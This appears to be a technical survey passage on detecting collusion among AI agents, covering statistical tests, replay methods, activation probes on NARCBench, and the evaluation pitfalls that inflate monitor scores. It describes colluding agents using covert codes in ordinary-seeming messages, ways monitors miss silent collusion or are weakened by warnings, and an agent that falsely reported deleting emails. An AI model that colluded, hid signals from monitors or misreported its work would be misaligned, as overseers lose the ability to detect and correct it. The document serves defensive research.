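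Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) × p(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of values. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were independent. When they are independent, every fraction equals 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total.

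Suppose the hospital has records of 100 glove auctions and classes each bid from suppliers A and B as high or low for that supplier. These counts are invented:

| | B bids high | B bids low |
|---|---:|---:|
| A bids high | 10 | 40 |
| A bids low | 40 | 10 |

Each supplier bids high half the time, so independent bids would put about 25 auctions in each cell. A cell with 40 auctions contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.271, and a cell with 10 contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or −0.132. The four cells add up to 0.278 bits. The maximum here is 1 bit, which the pair would reach if A's bid always revealed B's.

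The hospital can't conclude from 0.278 bits that the suppliers are taking turns. If the 40s and the 10s swapped places, the suppliers would usually bid high together and low together, and the mutual information would still be 0.278 bits. Two honest suppliers whose freight costs rise and fall together could easily produce that pattern. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the hospital can't use it to determine which supplier is following the other.

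The hospital can rule out freight costs as the explanation by comparing only auctions held when those costs were similar, but other explanations may remain. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes telling coordination from correlation as the fundamental difficulty in monitoring AI agents, because shared training data, similar architectures or a common environment can make independent agents look coordinated. For example, the bids of agents built on the same model move together slightly even when the agents have no contact.

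Estimated mutual information is almost never exactly zero, even for unrelated bids. In a table like the one above, chance alone gives about 0.007 bits on average. But if a monitor sorted A's messages into 20 types and compared them with B's high and low bids, chance would give about 0.14 bits, half as much as the suspicious pair. A monitor that uses more detailed categories therefore needs more auctions to keep this error small.

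A shuffling test accounts for chance by comparing the real record with scrambled copies of it. Ghanem proposes shuffling the agents' identities, on the reasoning that under honest competition it should not matter which name is attached to which bid.

Suppose five suppliers compete in 100 auctions, and the monitor counts how often the win passes directly from A to B, or from B to A, in consecutive auctions. It finds 20 such handovers. The monitor then shuffles the suppliers' names among the bids within each auction, counts again, and repeats this a few thousand times. The shuffled records average about 8 handovers, with a standard deviation of about 3. The test statistic is

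z = (observed count − average of shuffled counts) / standard deviation of shuffled counts

which is (20 − 8) / 3, or 4. Chance would very rarely produce a value that high.

The test is weak because it assumes that names are interchangeable. If A and B both have warehouses near the hospital, each might honestly win 40% of the auctions. The win would then pass between them about 32 times, and the test would flag them more strongly than the pair in the example.

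The monitor could instead shuffle the order of the auctions, which keeps each supplier's number of wins the same. The shuffled records would then also average about 32 handovers, and the false alarm would disappear. But the test could no longer use any evidence in the totals, so it would miss a pair that rigged the auctions to win more often without any pattern in the order of their wins.

The hospital also has to decide which pairs to test. Five suppliers form 10 pairs, and 20 form 190. If each test has a 1% false-positive rate, testing 190 honest pairs would flag about two, so the threshold for flagging a pair has to rise with the number of pairs tested.

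Tests of this kind do have a good record against human cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* reviews studies in which classifiers reliably separated rigged tenders from competitive ones, using the spread of the bids and signs that bidders were taking turns to win. Some classifiers worked in countries outside their training data, and some worked when only some of the bidders colluded. The researchers could train and check them on known cartel cases. But the same paper warns that when AI agents operate in a new kind of market, there may be no record of what competitive behaviour looks like. Competition authorities also treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof, which seems the right use for the hospital's test too.

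### Combining several statistics

Each of these statistics looks at one kind of evidence, and colluding agents might leave traces elsewhere. Ghanem's paper, dated August 2026, proposes a detector that computes five groups of measurements from the trace:

- the mutual information between an agent's output in a round and an outcome such as who won, estimated by a neural network across repeated runs
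- the identity-shuffling statistic
- how far the words and phrases in the messages depart from those expected in that context
- the timing of messages and actions, including how regular the intervals are
- the order of tool calls and the variety of their arguments

A classifier combines the measurements into one score, and honest runs determine the alarm threshold. Ghanem argues that combining the measurements would force agents to keep every kind of trace ordinary at once, which should limit how much they can communicate.

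The detector doesn't assume any particular code, but it does rely on assumptions about collusion, because its classifier uses runs labelled as honest or collusive to learn how to weigh the measurements. Ghanem plans to test it on codes that don't appear in the training runs, which would show whether the weights carry over to unfamiliar codes. Ghanem also worries that agents told to collude may be easier to detect than agents that learn to collude because it benefits them.

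The planned experiments use three settings: a sealed-bid procurement auction, a ring of reviewers who inflate one another's scores, and a code-review system shared by several firms. Groups would contain 4, 8 or 16 agents, with none, a quarter or half of them colluding, and the detector would be given all, half or a quarter of the trace. An opposing team would keep revising its code in response to the detector's scores. Ghanem would report how quickly detection declines over the rounds, because doing well only against a fixed code is little reason to trust a detector.

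This work has not yet produced empirical findings. The paper labels the numbers in its result tables as illustrative placeholders to be replaced with measured results. Its statements about strong or weak detection in the discussion of those tables are therefore predictions. Ghanem also derives a mathematical limit, independent of the tables, on what any detector of this kind can achieve.

Nobody has shown how often this system catches colluding agents or accuses honest ones, so readers should disregard any detection rate attributed to it. The design is reasonable, though, and it is probably the most relevant proposal here for a hospital that holds only the trace.

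### Measuring who gains from the outcome

Colosseum, a framework by Nakamura and colleagues, also examines what agents gained from their choices. It applies to agents that are supposed to work as a team. In one simulation, agents divide software tasks among themselves. In another, hospital departments schedule patients while a supply agent moves stock such as IV kits between hospitals. In a third, agents arrange meetings. The agents talk before they act.

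The measurement depends on an agent's regret, which is the reward it could have had from its best available choice, with the other agents' choices held fixed, minus the reward it got. If an agent took a task worth 9 to it when it could have taken one worth 10, its regret is 1. The simulation's designers wrote the reward rules, so they can calculate regret exactly.

Colosseum then compares a suspected coalition with the rest of the team:

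coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

Suppose agents A and B are the suspected coalition and have a regret of 1 each, while C and D have regrets of 5 and 3. The others average 4 and the coalition averages 1, so the coalition advantage is 3. A positive value means the coalition came closer to its best available outcome than the others did to theirs. The framework also calculates the whole team's regret, which is the gap between the total reward and the best possible total.

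In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues ran teams built on each of 19 models. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they use it to collude, and compared the results with runs in which all agents shared one public channel. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, and the message judge's score rose by at least one point on its 0-to-5 scale in 2 models. When the prompt told the two agents to maximise their combined reward, both counts were 15 of 19.

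The figure of 11 is weak evidence that the private channel had an effect. If it had none and each model was equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time. The chance of 15 or more is about 1 in 100, so the instructed pairs probably did gain an advantage.

In the paper's significance tests, too, a private channel led uninstructed pairs, on average, to talk in ways that the judge found more collusive, without reliably changing who benefited. Each model played the same ten randomly generated scenarios with and without the channel. Across models, the judge's score rose by an average of 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain.

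Nakamura and colleagues expanded their test of GPT-4.1-mini from 10 scenarios to 50. The model's coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because its first result was high, which makes a positive result in the larger test more likely. They call the finding exploratory.

It is also unclear how much of the change in conversation is due to secrecy, because the private channel gave the two agents an extra place to talk. The paper acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of privacy from that of the extra channel. The judge might also rate a conversation as more suspicious because it excludes the rest of the team.

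Even so, comparing messages with actions reveals something that neither shows alone. Some agents planned in their messages to favour each other but then chose ordinary actions, which the paper calls collusion on paper. Others gained an advantage with little in their messages to explain it. A monitor that reads only messages would flag the first group for plans they did not carry out and miss the second group.

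In the hospital simulation, when a coalition that included the supply agent tried to benefit itself without harming overall performance, it usually gained an advantage while the team's regret stayed close to its normal level. An overseer who tracked only overall performance would probably have noticed nothing, which is a reason to track how rewards are distributed as well. Coalitions of departments alone did worse because they controlled fewer resources. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the agents with the most control over shared resources need the closest monitoring.

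They also tested a monitor that could read the private channel. In 40 pairs of runs with agents told to favour their coalition, a model read the private messages and reported any joint planning to the whole team. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. This is encouraging for message monitoring, since the monitor was a small model of the same type as the agents. But the agents wrote their plans out in words, and the monitor had access to the channel they used. The experiment also did not measure how often such a monitor would interrupt harmless planning.

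Coalition advantage would be difficult to apply to the glove auction. The calculation requires each agent's reward for every choice it could have made, but the hospital does not know the suppliers' costs or the lowest price each would accept. The suppliers are also rivals, with no common objective to measure them against. The hospital could estimate their costs, but an error in an estimate could look like an advantage for the supplier it affected.

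The monitor also has to know which agents to suspect. Colosseum's experiments fix the coalition in advance. Five suppliers can form 25 coalitions of two to four members, and one of these will have the highest advantage even if every supplier is honest. A monitor that searched all of them would need the same kind of correction as one that tests many pairs for mutual information. Colosseum's simulations also end after one round of decisions, whereas suppliers in a real auction may give something up this month in return for a favour next month.

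### Rewording a message and replaying the decision

Denamganaï's method, Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (PoPLi), tests directly whether an agent is reacting to something hidden in a message. Suppose agents A and B have privately agreed that a certain feature of A's wording means "lower your price". If somebody rewords A's message without changing its ordinary meaning, the feature disappears and B should behave differently. An agent that doesn't know about the agreement should behave as before.

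The test has four steps:

1. Take the prompt that B received at a particular turn, including A's message.
2. Have another model reword A's message without changing what it says.
3. Run B's model several times on the original prompt and several times on the reworded one, and record its actions.
4. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of B's model that has B's role and the public history but not its private instructions, memory or notes.

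The outsider is included because rewording might change an honest agent's behaviour too, for instance if the new version sounds more urgent. The outsider should then react as much as B does, and the two effects should cancel.

PoPLi measures each reaction by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities:

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where a runs over the possible actions. If B lowers its price in 80% of runs with the original message and 20% with the reworded one, and otherwise holds it, the distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. A distance of 0 means that rewording made no difference, and 1 means that it changed the behaviour completely. Writing "listening" for the average of this distance over the turns tested, the measure is

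PoPLi = listening(partner) − listening(outsider)

Language models vary from run to run, so two batches of replies to the same message will differ a little. Denamganaï estimates this variation by replaying the unchanged message in two batches, and subtracts the distance between them. Without this correction, a partner that was merely more erratic than the outsider would appear to be following a code.

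The test took place in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash. Each market lasted ten hours. Sellers could change their asking prices and send one message an hour, and a script wrote the messages of one member of the suspected pair. There were five kinds of market, with ten markets of each:

- no collusion
- a pair whose bonuses depended on their combined profit, with neutral messages
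- the same bonus, with one seller openly stating what it would do with its price
- the same bonus, with a covert code telling the partner whether to hold or lower its price
- the same bonus and code, with a stated intention that agreed with the code in some hours and contradicted it in others

Denamganaï replayed 40 hours from each kind of market except the last, where the replays covered 40 hours of agreement and 40 of contradiction. The table compares PoPLi with the message monitor that read every seller's messages. The monitor that read only the scripted seller's messages flagged nothing in any row.

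| Kind of market | PoPLi (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the message monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, covert code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
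| Code and stated intention conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 (same markets as the row above) |

The gap was large whenever there was a code and close to zero otherwise. But the message monitor raised the fewest alarms in the markets where the pair relied only on the code.

In an earlier version of the comparison, rewording changed the partner's behaviour by 0.615 and the outsider's by 0.000, so the whole gap came from the partner. The outsider did respond to the content of messages in which a seller openly stated its intention, so it was not simply ignoring them, though the effect on the main measure was small (0.05, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.10).

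Denamganaï also checked that the replays were faithful by rerunning the partner's unchanged prompt. The most common reply matched the logged action in 84% of turns in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. A model classified the rewording as keeping the meaning in all 80 of the earlier messages and 151 of the 160 later ones. However, the same model had done the rewording, and in a preliminary check it had identified only 81% of message pairs with the same meaning.

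The result depends on several assumptions, and a real investigation might not meet them:

- **Logged prompts.** As with any replay, the investigator needs the partner's complete prompt, which a platform that runs both agents would have.
- **Access to the same model.** Otherwise the replays would describe some other agent's reactions. A supplier that has since updated its model may be unable to reproduce the old behaviour.
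- **Colluders who do not adapt.** The agents in the experiment neither knew about the test nor tried to defeat it.
- **A code carried by wording.** If the agreement depends on what a message says, rewording leaves it intact and the gap is zero.

The outsider uses the same model as the partner, so the comparison also assumes that the agents don't coordinate through a habit the model picked up in training. If they do, the outsider has the same habit and will react the same way, which shrinks the gap. Denamganaï suggests also trying an outsider built on a different model, but has not yet done so.

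A positive gap does not prove collusion either. It shows that the partner gives the wording a private meaning, but that meaning might be innocent, such as a shorthand that the agents' firms use to save time. Denamganaï lists harmless shorthand as something still to test. An investigator who found a large gap would have to ask what the agents were using the private meaning for.

The published figures are also averages across 40 hours from ten markets. They show that markets with a code differ from markets without one, but they don't provide the true-positive and false-positive rates for judging one pair in one market, which an auditor would need before accusing anyone. Collecting the evidence takes fairly few model calls. The later experiments used 7,360 replies to check 160 hours, or 46 for each hour checked.

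These results come from one market, one model and a code given to the agents in their instructions. They are still the clearest measured success against a covert channel among these methods, but getting them required more information than most outside monitors have.

### Which detector covers which route

None of the detectors in the table uses activations, unlike the white-box probes that *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* tests on its collusion benchmark, NARCBench. An operator would need more than one of the table's detectors to cover all three routes to coordination.

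| Detector | Agreement in plain words | Covert channel | Aligned incentives without relevant messages | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads messages | Yes, if it has the channel the agents use, but it may also flag honest talk | No, if the messages look ordinary | No | Messages |
| Mutual information and shuffling tests | Only if the agreement changes the agents' actions | Only if the partner's actions reveal the dependence | Sometimes, but shared costs or models can look the same | Both agents' actions over many rounds |
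| Coalition advantage | Only if the coalition gains | Only if the coalition gains | Only if the coalition gains | Rewards for every possible choice, and a suspected coalition |
| PoPLi | No | Yes, for a code carried by wording | No | Complete prompts and the same model |
| Ghanem's combined detector | Not yet measured | Designed for this, but not yet measured | Not yet measured | Messages, tool calls and timing, plus labelled runs for training |

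## How test design and access to internals change the scores

White-box probes, which read agents' activations, have reached an AUROC of 1.00 in collusion tests where monitors that read only messages did little better than guessing. Much of that difference comes from how researchers built the tests, and it shrinks considerably under stricter controls. The published scores therefore overstate how close white-box detection of collusion is to being solved, and how strong a reason the hospital has to demand access to its suppliers' models.

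### NARCBench

NARCBench, the benchmark from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, has three parts. The main part, Core, contains 50 scenarios from 17 fields, including medicine, finance and the military. In each scenario, a committee of four agents votes between two options. In the collusion runs, some of the agents first talk in a private channel and are instructed to steer the vote towards the worse option without revealing that they are working together. Each scenario also has a run without colluders, which makes 100 runs in total.

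The second part, Transfer, tests detectors in unfamiliar situations. Its 72 runs cover six kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review, manipulating a stock price and slanting news coverage.

The third part, Stego, is a blackjack game with two colluders and two honest players. One colluder counts cards and the other places the large bets. They agree on a code in private, and the counter then uses ordinary-looking table talk to tell its partner how favourable the remaining cards are. Stego has 20 games with a different code each time and 20 honest games.

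Even strong Claude models, used as text monitors, could not tell rigged blackjack games from honest ones by reading the transcript unless they first saw a few examples of this kind of code. When Claude Sonnet saw examples from the probes' training data instead, it caught 11 of the 20 rigged games.

The team trained probes on Core for four open-weight models. A probe gives each agent a score, which is higher when the agent's activations look more like those of colluders in the training runs. The monitor then needs a verdict on the whole group, and the team tried five ways of reaching one:

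- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score in the group.
- Deception Split takes the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.
- The Asymmetry Probe feeds the Deception Split, the mean, the range and the variance of the scores into a classifier.
- Sorted Concatenation lines up the agents' full activations from most to least suspicious and trains a classifier on the result.
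- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4. Peak Suspicion gives 2.1 and Deception Split gives 2.0. If an honest committee were discussing fraud, the topic might raise all four scores, to 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. Peak Suspicion would still give 2.1, but Deception Split would fall to 0.2. Deception Split's weakness is that it assumes exactly two colluders. None of the five methods was best on every task, which the paper attributes to differences in how many agents collude and how strongly their collusion shows.

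On Core, all four models reached an AUROC of 1.00, even though the team always tested on fields left out of training. The best method for each model, trained only on committees, also reached 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack. Transfer was harder, and the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of its collusion runs at a 1% false-positive rate.

That false-positive rate is also uncertain. Transfer has only 36 honest runs, so a rate of 1% means no false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 8% of honest runs would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 36.

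### Monitors that can see the vote

In NARCBench's committees, every colluder has instructions to collude and no honest agent does, and the monitor scores each run after the vote. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested how well probes do without these clues. It reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, which produced 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 comparison runs.

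An attempt counted as successful if every colluder voted for the option it was told to push, so a monitor can find successful collusion from the votes alone. A rule that flagged any run with a vote for that option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and found nothing before it. The scores of two judge models that read the public conversation fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it, so including the votes inflates the scores of black-box monitors too.

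Researchers can control for this by scoring each run before anyone votes and counting every attempt, including the 588 that failed. Storf and colleagues' test had a similar gap because it left out uncompleted secret tasks.

### Agents that refuse to collude

The most informative control is a group of agents that refuse to collude. They receive exactly the same instructions and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence telling them that they have decided not to take part, and they then decline in the private channel. A probe should score them like honest agents if it responds to an agent's decision, and like colluders if it responds to the instructions.

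NARCBench's probe recipe ranked colluders above refusers only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Another detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations drift from those of normal agents. The researchers rebuilt it because its code is not public, and their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

They then trained a new probe with refusers labeled as honest. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but it could have done this by detecting the extra sentence. To check, they removed the instructions and private messages and ran the model again on the same public messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

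The drop was smaller on a code-review task and on two other models, where the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The instruction therefore seems to carry most but not all of the signal. Part of the drop may also come from giving the probe a kind of input absent from its training data.

In some runs, the colluders ignored their instructions, made no private deal and did not vote for the option they were meant to push. The new probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which colluders acted and 5% of the refusers' runs.

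| Detector | AUROC in the easier test | AUROC with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that reads the votes | 0.990, after the vote | Finds nothing before the vote |
| Judge models reading the public conversation | 0.97, after the vote | 0.67, before the vote |
| NARCBench's probe recipe | 1.00, on NARCBench Core | 0.46, colluders against refusers |
| AcMAS, rebuilt | 0.93, colluders against ordinary honest agents | 0.57, colluders against refusers |
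| Classifier using only message length, message count, speaking position and group size | 0.88, colluders against ordinary honest agents | 0.54, colluders against refusers |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest | 1.00, colluders against refusers | 0.61, same test without the instructions |

The classifier in the fifth row scores 0.88 without using words or activations, which suggests that distinguishing an instructed colluder from an ordinary honest agent was not a demanding test.

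### Agents that choose for themselves

Refusers still differ from colluders by one sentence in the prompt. To remove that difference, the researchers gave another set of agents identical instructions and told them that joining the scheme was their own decision. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on them cannot use a difference in instructions to tell the two groups apart.

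This "decision probe" separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios, using only the clearest joiners. It still had an AUROC of 0.73 on the earlier test of colluders against refusers without their instructions. The activations therefore contain some information about what an agent has decided.

The monitor was much weaker than these scores suggest. At a 1% false-positive rate, the first version caught 19% of the collusion attempts. Adding more kinds of honest behaviour to its training raised this to 45%, but adding more joiners did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that had coordinated in private for honest reasons. In the glove market, it might flag two suppliers that had agreed to share a delivery van.

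An agent can also have a goal that appears in no prompt. The researchers fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies, with the instructions removed, and these agents voted for the target option 96% of the time. The probe that had relied mostly on instructions reached an AUROC of 0.995 in distinguishing them from agents fine-tuned on honest replies. Two methods that used the agents' public messages reached 0.76 and 0.81.

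This is the best evidence that probes can detect more than an instruction, but it comes from only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected some other trace of the training replies. Its alarm threshold also failed, because it flagged 21% of the runs with honestly fine-tuned agents as well as every run with a hidden goal. The decision probe raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the runs with a hidden goal.

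Results are worse when nobody tells or trains the agents to collude. The NARCBench team tried its probes in a setting designed by Shi and colleagues, where two agents review each other's work but a bug prevents them from checking it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the team counted as collusion, but the agents mentioned coordination in only 2 of those rounds. One of the five methods scored 0.73, another scored 0.64, and the other three were at chance. The team acknowledges that some of these agents may simply have shown poor judgement.

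Shi and colleagues also released episodes in which the agents colluded openly. On these, the probe from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* scored 0.50, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.89. A probe trained on instructed collusion can therefore miss collusion that is plain from the messages.

### How much of the gap remains

A text monitor cannot detect collusion that leaves no evidence in the text. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for its option in public before the vote. To measure what the public record contains, the researchers had a model label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier detected 5% of all attempts and none of the 57% in which the colluders stayed silent. The probe trained with refusers detected 77% of those silent attempts.

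The researchers call this classifier an upper bound on what a text monitor could achieve, but two other monitors in their study exceeded it. At the same false-positive rate, a judge model reading the same conversations caught 25% of attempts, and a word-counting classifier caught 20%. These monitors must have detected the colluders from something besides the agents' stated positions, perhaps their tone or hedging.

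The silent attempts were also less harmful. They made up only 19% of the successful attempts, and about one silent attempt in seven succeeded.

These catch rates allow a fair comparison, because all of them come from the same runs, before the vote and at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---:|
| NARCBench's probe recipe | 6% |
| Best judge model reading the public conversation | 25% |
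| Decision probe, best version | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest | 86% |

A white-box probe that mostly reads the instruction beat the best text monitor by 61 percentage points, and one that reads the decision beat it by 20. The original recipe did worse than the text monitor. Even the 20-point lead is uncertain, because the researchers tried several versions of the decision probe and did not test the largest commercial models as judges.

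Detecting an instruction is still useful to a monitor that cannot see an agent's prompt, because it could reveal that somebody had tampered with a supplier's agent. But a detector of this kind would also flag an agent that had received a collusive offer and turned it down.

### Comparing agents' internals with one another

The NARCBench probes need labelled examples of collusion. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) propose J-PACT, a method that works without such examples. It translates each agent's activations into words the model is inclined to produce at that point, then looks for words that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group.

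J-PACT first works out what share z of an agent's total weight each word has. For agents i and j, the amount they share is

g(i, j) = √(z_i × z_j)

J-PACT subtracts from this the average amount that i and j each share with outsiders, and sets negative results to zero. Suppose the word "conceal" has a share of 0.16 for agent A, 0.09 for B, and 0.01 for both C and D. A and B share √(0.16 × 0.09), or 0.12. A shares 0.04 with each outsider and B shares 0.03, for an average of 0.035. The difference, 0.085, is the contrast for A and B. J-PACT averages these contrasts over words, layers and turns to score each pair, and the run's score is that of its highest-scoring pair.

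Averaged over four models, J-PACT reached an AUROC of 0.921 on Core and 0.991 on blackjack, compared with 0.993 and 0.999 for the NARCBench probes. On Transfer, J-PACT fell to 0.519, close to guessing, while the probes scored 0.729. Molinari and Bettineschi attribute the fall to an assumption that honest agents are interchangeable. In Transfer, one agent may be a developer and the other three reviewers, so honest reviewers share words that the developer does not use. J-PACT also has only one observation of each agent in those scenarios.

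Bidders in the glove auction all have the same role, but J-PACT also requires them to run on the same model. It also can't tell the colluding pair from the other two agents in a group of four. NARCBench has no agents that were told to collude and refused, so J-PACT's scores there don't show whether colluders use the same words because they are colluding or because they have read the same instructions.

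Agents may also communicate without text, by passing activations directly between models. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, built a monitor for a platform that hosts the agents and can inspect this traffic. The monitor checks whether a message is unusual compared with normal traffic and whether it changed the receiver's bid. For the second check, it compares the bid with one from a matching run in which the platform blocked the message or the message was harmless. In simulated auctions, the monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents came from the same model family and 0.854 when they came from different ones.

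Kaur and colleagues then ran markets of 25, 50, 75 and 100 bidders, with 10% or 20% of the bidders in a cartel. The AUROC was between 0.917 and 1.000, and it was 1.000 in both markets with 100 bidders. In those two markets, the monitor had to inspect only 10 or 20 messages, although 100 bidders form 9,900 possible sender-receiver pairs.

These results are less impressive than they look. Each market provided 2 to 12 test groups, each with one colluding decision and three matched decisions without collusion. The check for unusual messages scored only 0.50 to 0.67, whereas the comparison with a matching run scored 1.000 every time. The monitor therefore needs a matching run for each new case, much as the replay test needs a rerun of the partner's prompt. The workload was low because the experiment scheduled such messages only between cartel members. The code was also fixed in advance, and the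 receiver had instructions to expect a private signal.

### A high AUROC with a low catch rate

In one recent test, probes had a very high AUROC but a low catch rate. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email and shopping, and put them under pressure with corrupted files, usage limits or orders from an authority. One agent that had used up its query limit deleted no emails but reported deleting all the ones the user wanted gone.

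Zhang and colleagues replayed the agents' transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probes never used the agents' own activations. A black-box monitor with the full trace and a copy of an open model could do the same, so probing does not always require access to the monitored agent's internals.

The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with a false claim and 295 without one. Its catch rate depended heavily on the threshold:

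| False-positive rate per neutral turn | Runs with false claims caught |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

The AUROC is so high because it averages the catch rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. A detector that catches everything at a 5% false-positive rate has an AUROC close to 1, even if it catches very little at 1%. The rates in the table are for single turns, but the agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than the table suggests.

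### Uncertain labels and missing runs

All these scores, like those of black-box detectors, depend on the test cases being labelled correctly. Suppose a detector catches 80% of rigged auctions and flags 1% of honest ones. If 5% of the auctions that testers labelled honest are actually rigged, the measured false-positive rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 5%, which is five times the true rate. Doubtful labels may also have inflated the measured false-positive rate in Denamganaï's simulated markets.

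Mistakes in the labels can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. If a judge model labels the cases from the same transcripts the detector reads, both may misclassify a deceptive agent because of the same plausible excuse, and the test will count the detector's mistake as a correct answer.

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) examines labels that simple programs assign to traces. Agents worked on arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result in about 15% of calls. One program counted a result as verified if the agent repeated the same calculation. Agents often replaced the wrong value without repeating the call, so the program recorded no check. It could also record a check when an agent was stuck in a loop. Agreement between the program and human reviewers had a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect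 agreement.

Leaving out failed or undecided runs can change a score just as much. In a small pilot by Adeniji and colleagues, the model nemotron-3-ultra solved 20 of 30 problems and ran out of steps on the other 10. Its accuracy is 67% if the unfinished runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. Mistral-Large-3 also solved 20 of 30, but eight of its runs ended in server errors. Excluding those raises its accuracy from 67% to 91%.

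The same problem affects measurements of deception. The judge in AgentDecept reached a decision on 405 of GPT-6 Astra's 477 runs and labelled 7 of them deceptive, which gives the published rate of 1.7%. Depending on how many of the 72 unresolved runs were deceptive, the rate over all 477 could be from 1.5% to 16.6%. If the unresolved runs are the hardest to judge, a detector tested without them will probably do better in the test than in use.

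### Controls for a fair test

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* includes a list of controls for testing collusion monitors, whether they read text or activations. Together with the problems in the labels, it suggests the following requirements:

- Score every attempt before the agents vote or the auction closes, and include the attempts that fail.
- Include agents that receive the instruction to collude and refuse, as well as agents that coordinate privately for honest reasons.
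- Give some agents the same prompt and let them choose. Also include collusion that comes from training or incentives, with no instruction at all.
- For a probe, remove the instruction from the context and score the same messages again.
- Compare the monitor with a classifier that sees only message length and speaking order, and with the best available reader of the public conversation.
- Test on new scenarios, wordings and roles, and reset the threshold on honest runs from the new setting. When the researchers moved a threshold between committees and code reviews, a 1% false-positive rate became 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.
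- Tell some of the agents about the monitor. A warning alone cut the share of attempts that one probe caught from 87% to 71%.
- Have people check a sample of the labels without seeing the monitor's verdicts. Report how many runs were undecided, unfinished or lost to errors, and how far they could move the result.
- Report the catch rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, as Ghanem also proposes, with enough honest runs to measure them.

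## Detector panels and their stated confidence

If one detector misses too many rigged auctions, the hospital could run several and combine their verdicts. This would help a great deal if the detectors made mistakes independently, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine of them provided little more information than two independent judges would. A detector's stated confidence is often a poor estimate of the probability that its verdict is right, but it can still help the hospital decide which cases to look at first.

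### Why several detectors should beat one

Suppose each detector judges 70% of auctions correctly and the detectors' errors are independent. A majority of three is right when at least two are right, which has a probability of 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78%. With nine detectors the probability is 90%, and with 25 it is 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect for juries in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows.

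The other detectors in a panel can outvote one detector's mistake only if they don't make it too. If a bidder's remark about freight costs leads one detector in a panel of nine to classify a high bid as innocent, it may well lead the other eight to do the same. Detectors that read the same trace have the same gaps in their evidence, and developers train language models on overlapping data with similar methods.

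### Effective votes

The number of effective votes is the number of independent detectors that would carry as much information as a panel with correlated errors. A detector's error on a case is 1 if it gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The derivation assumes that these errors have the same variance, σ², for every detector, and that the average correlation between two detectors' errors is φ. A φ of 0 means the errors are uncorrelated on average, and a φ of 1 means the detectors fail on exactly the same cases.

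The average error of k detectors then has the variance

Var = (1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The kσ² comes from the detectors individually, and the other term comes from the k(k − 1) ways of pairing one detector with another. With m independent detectors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

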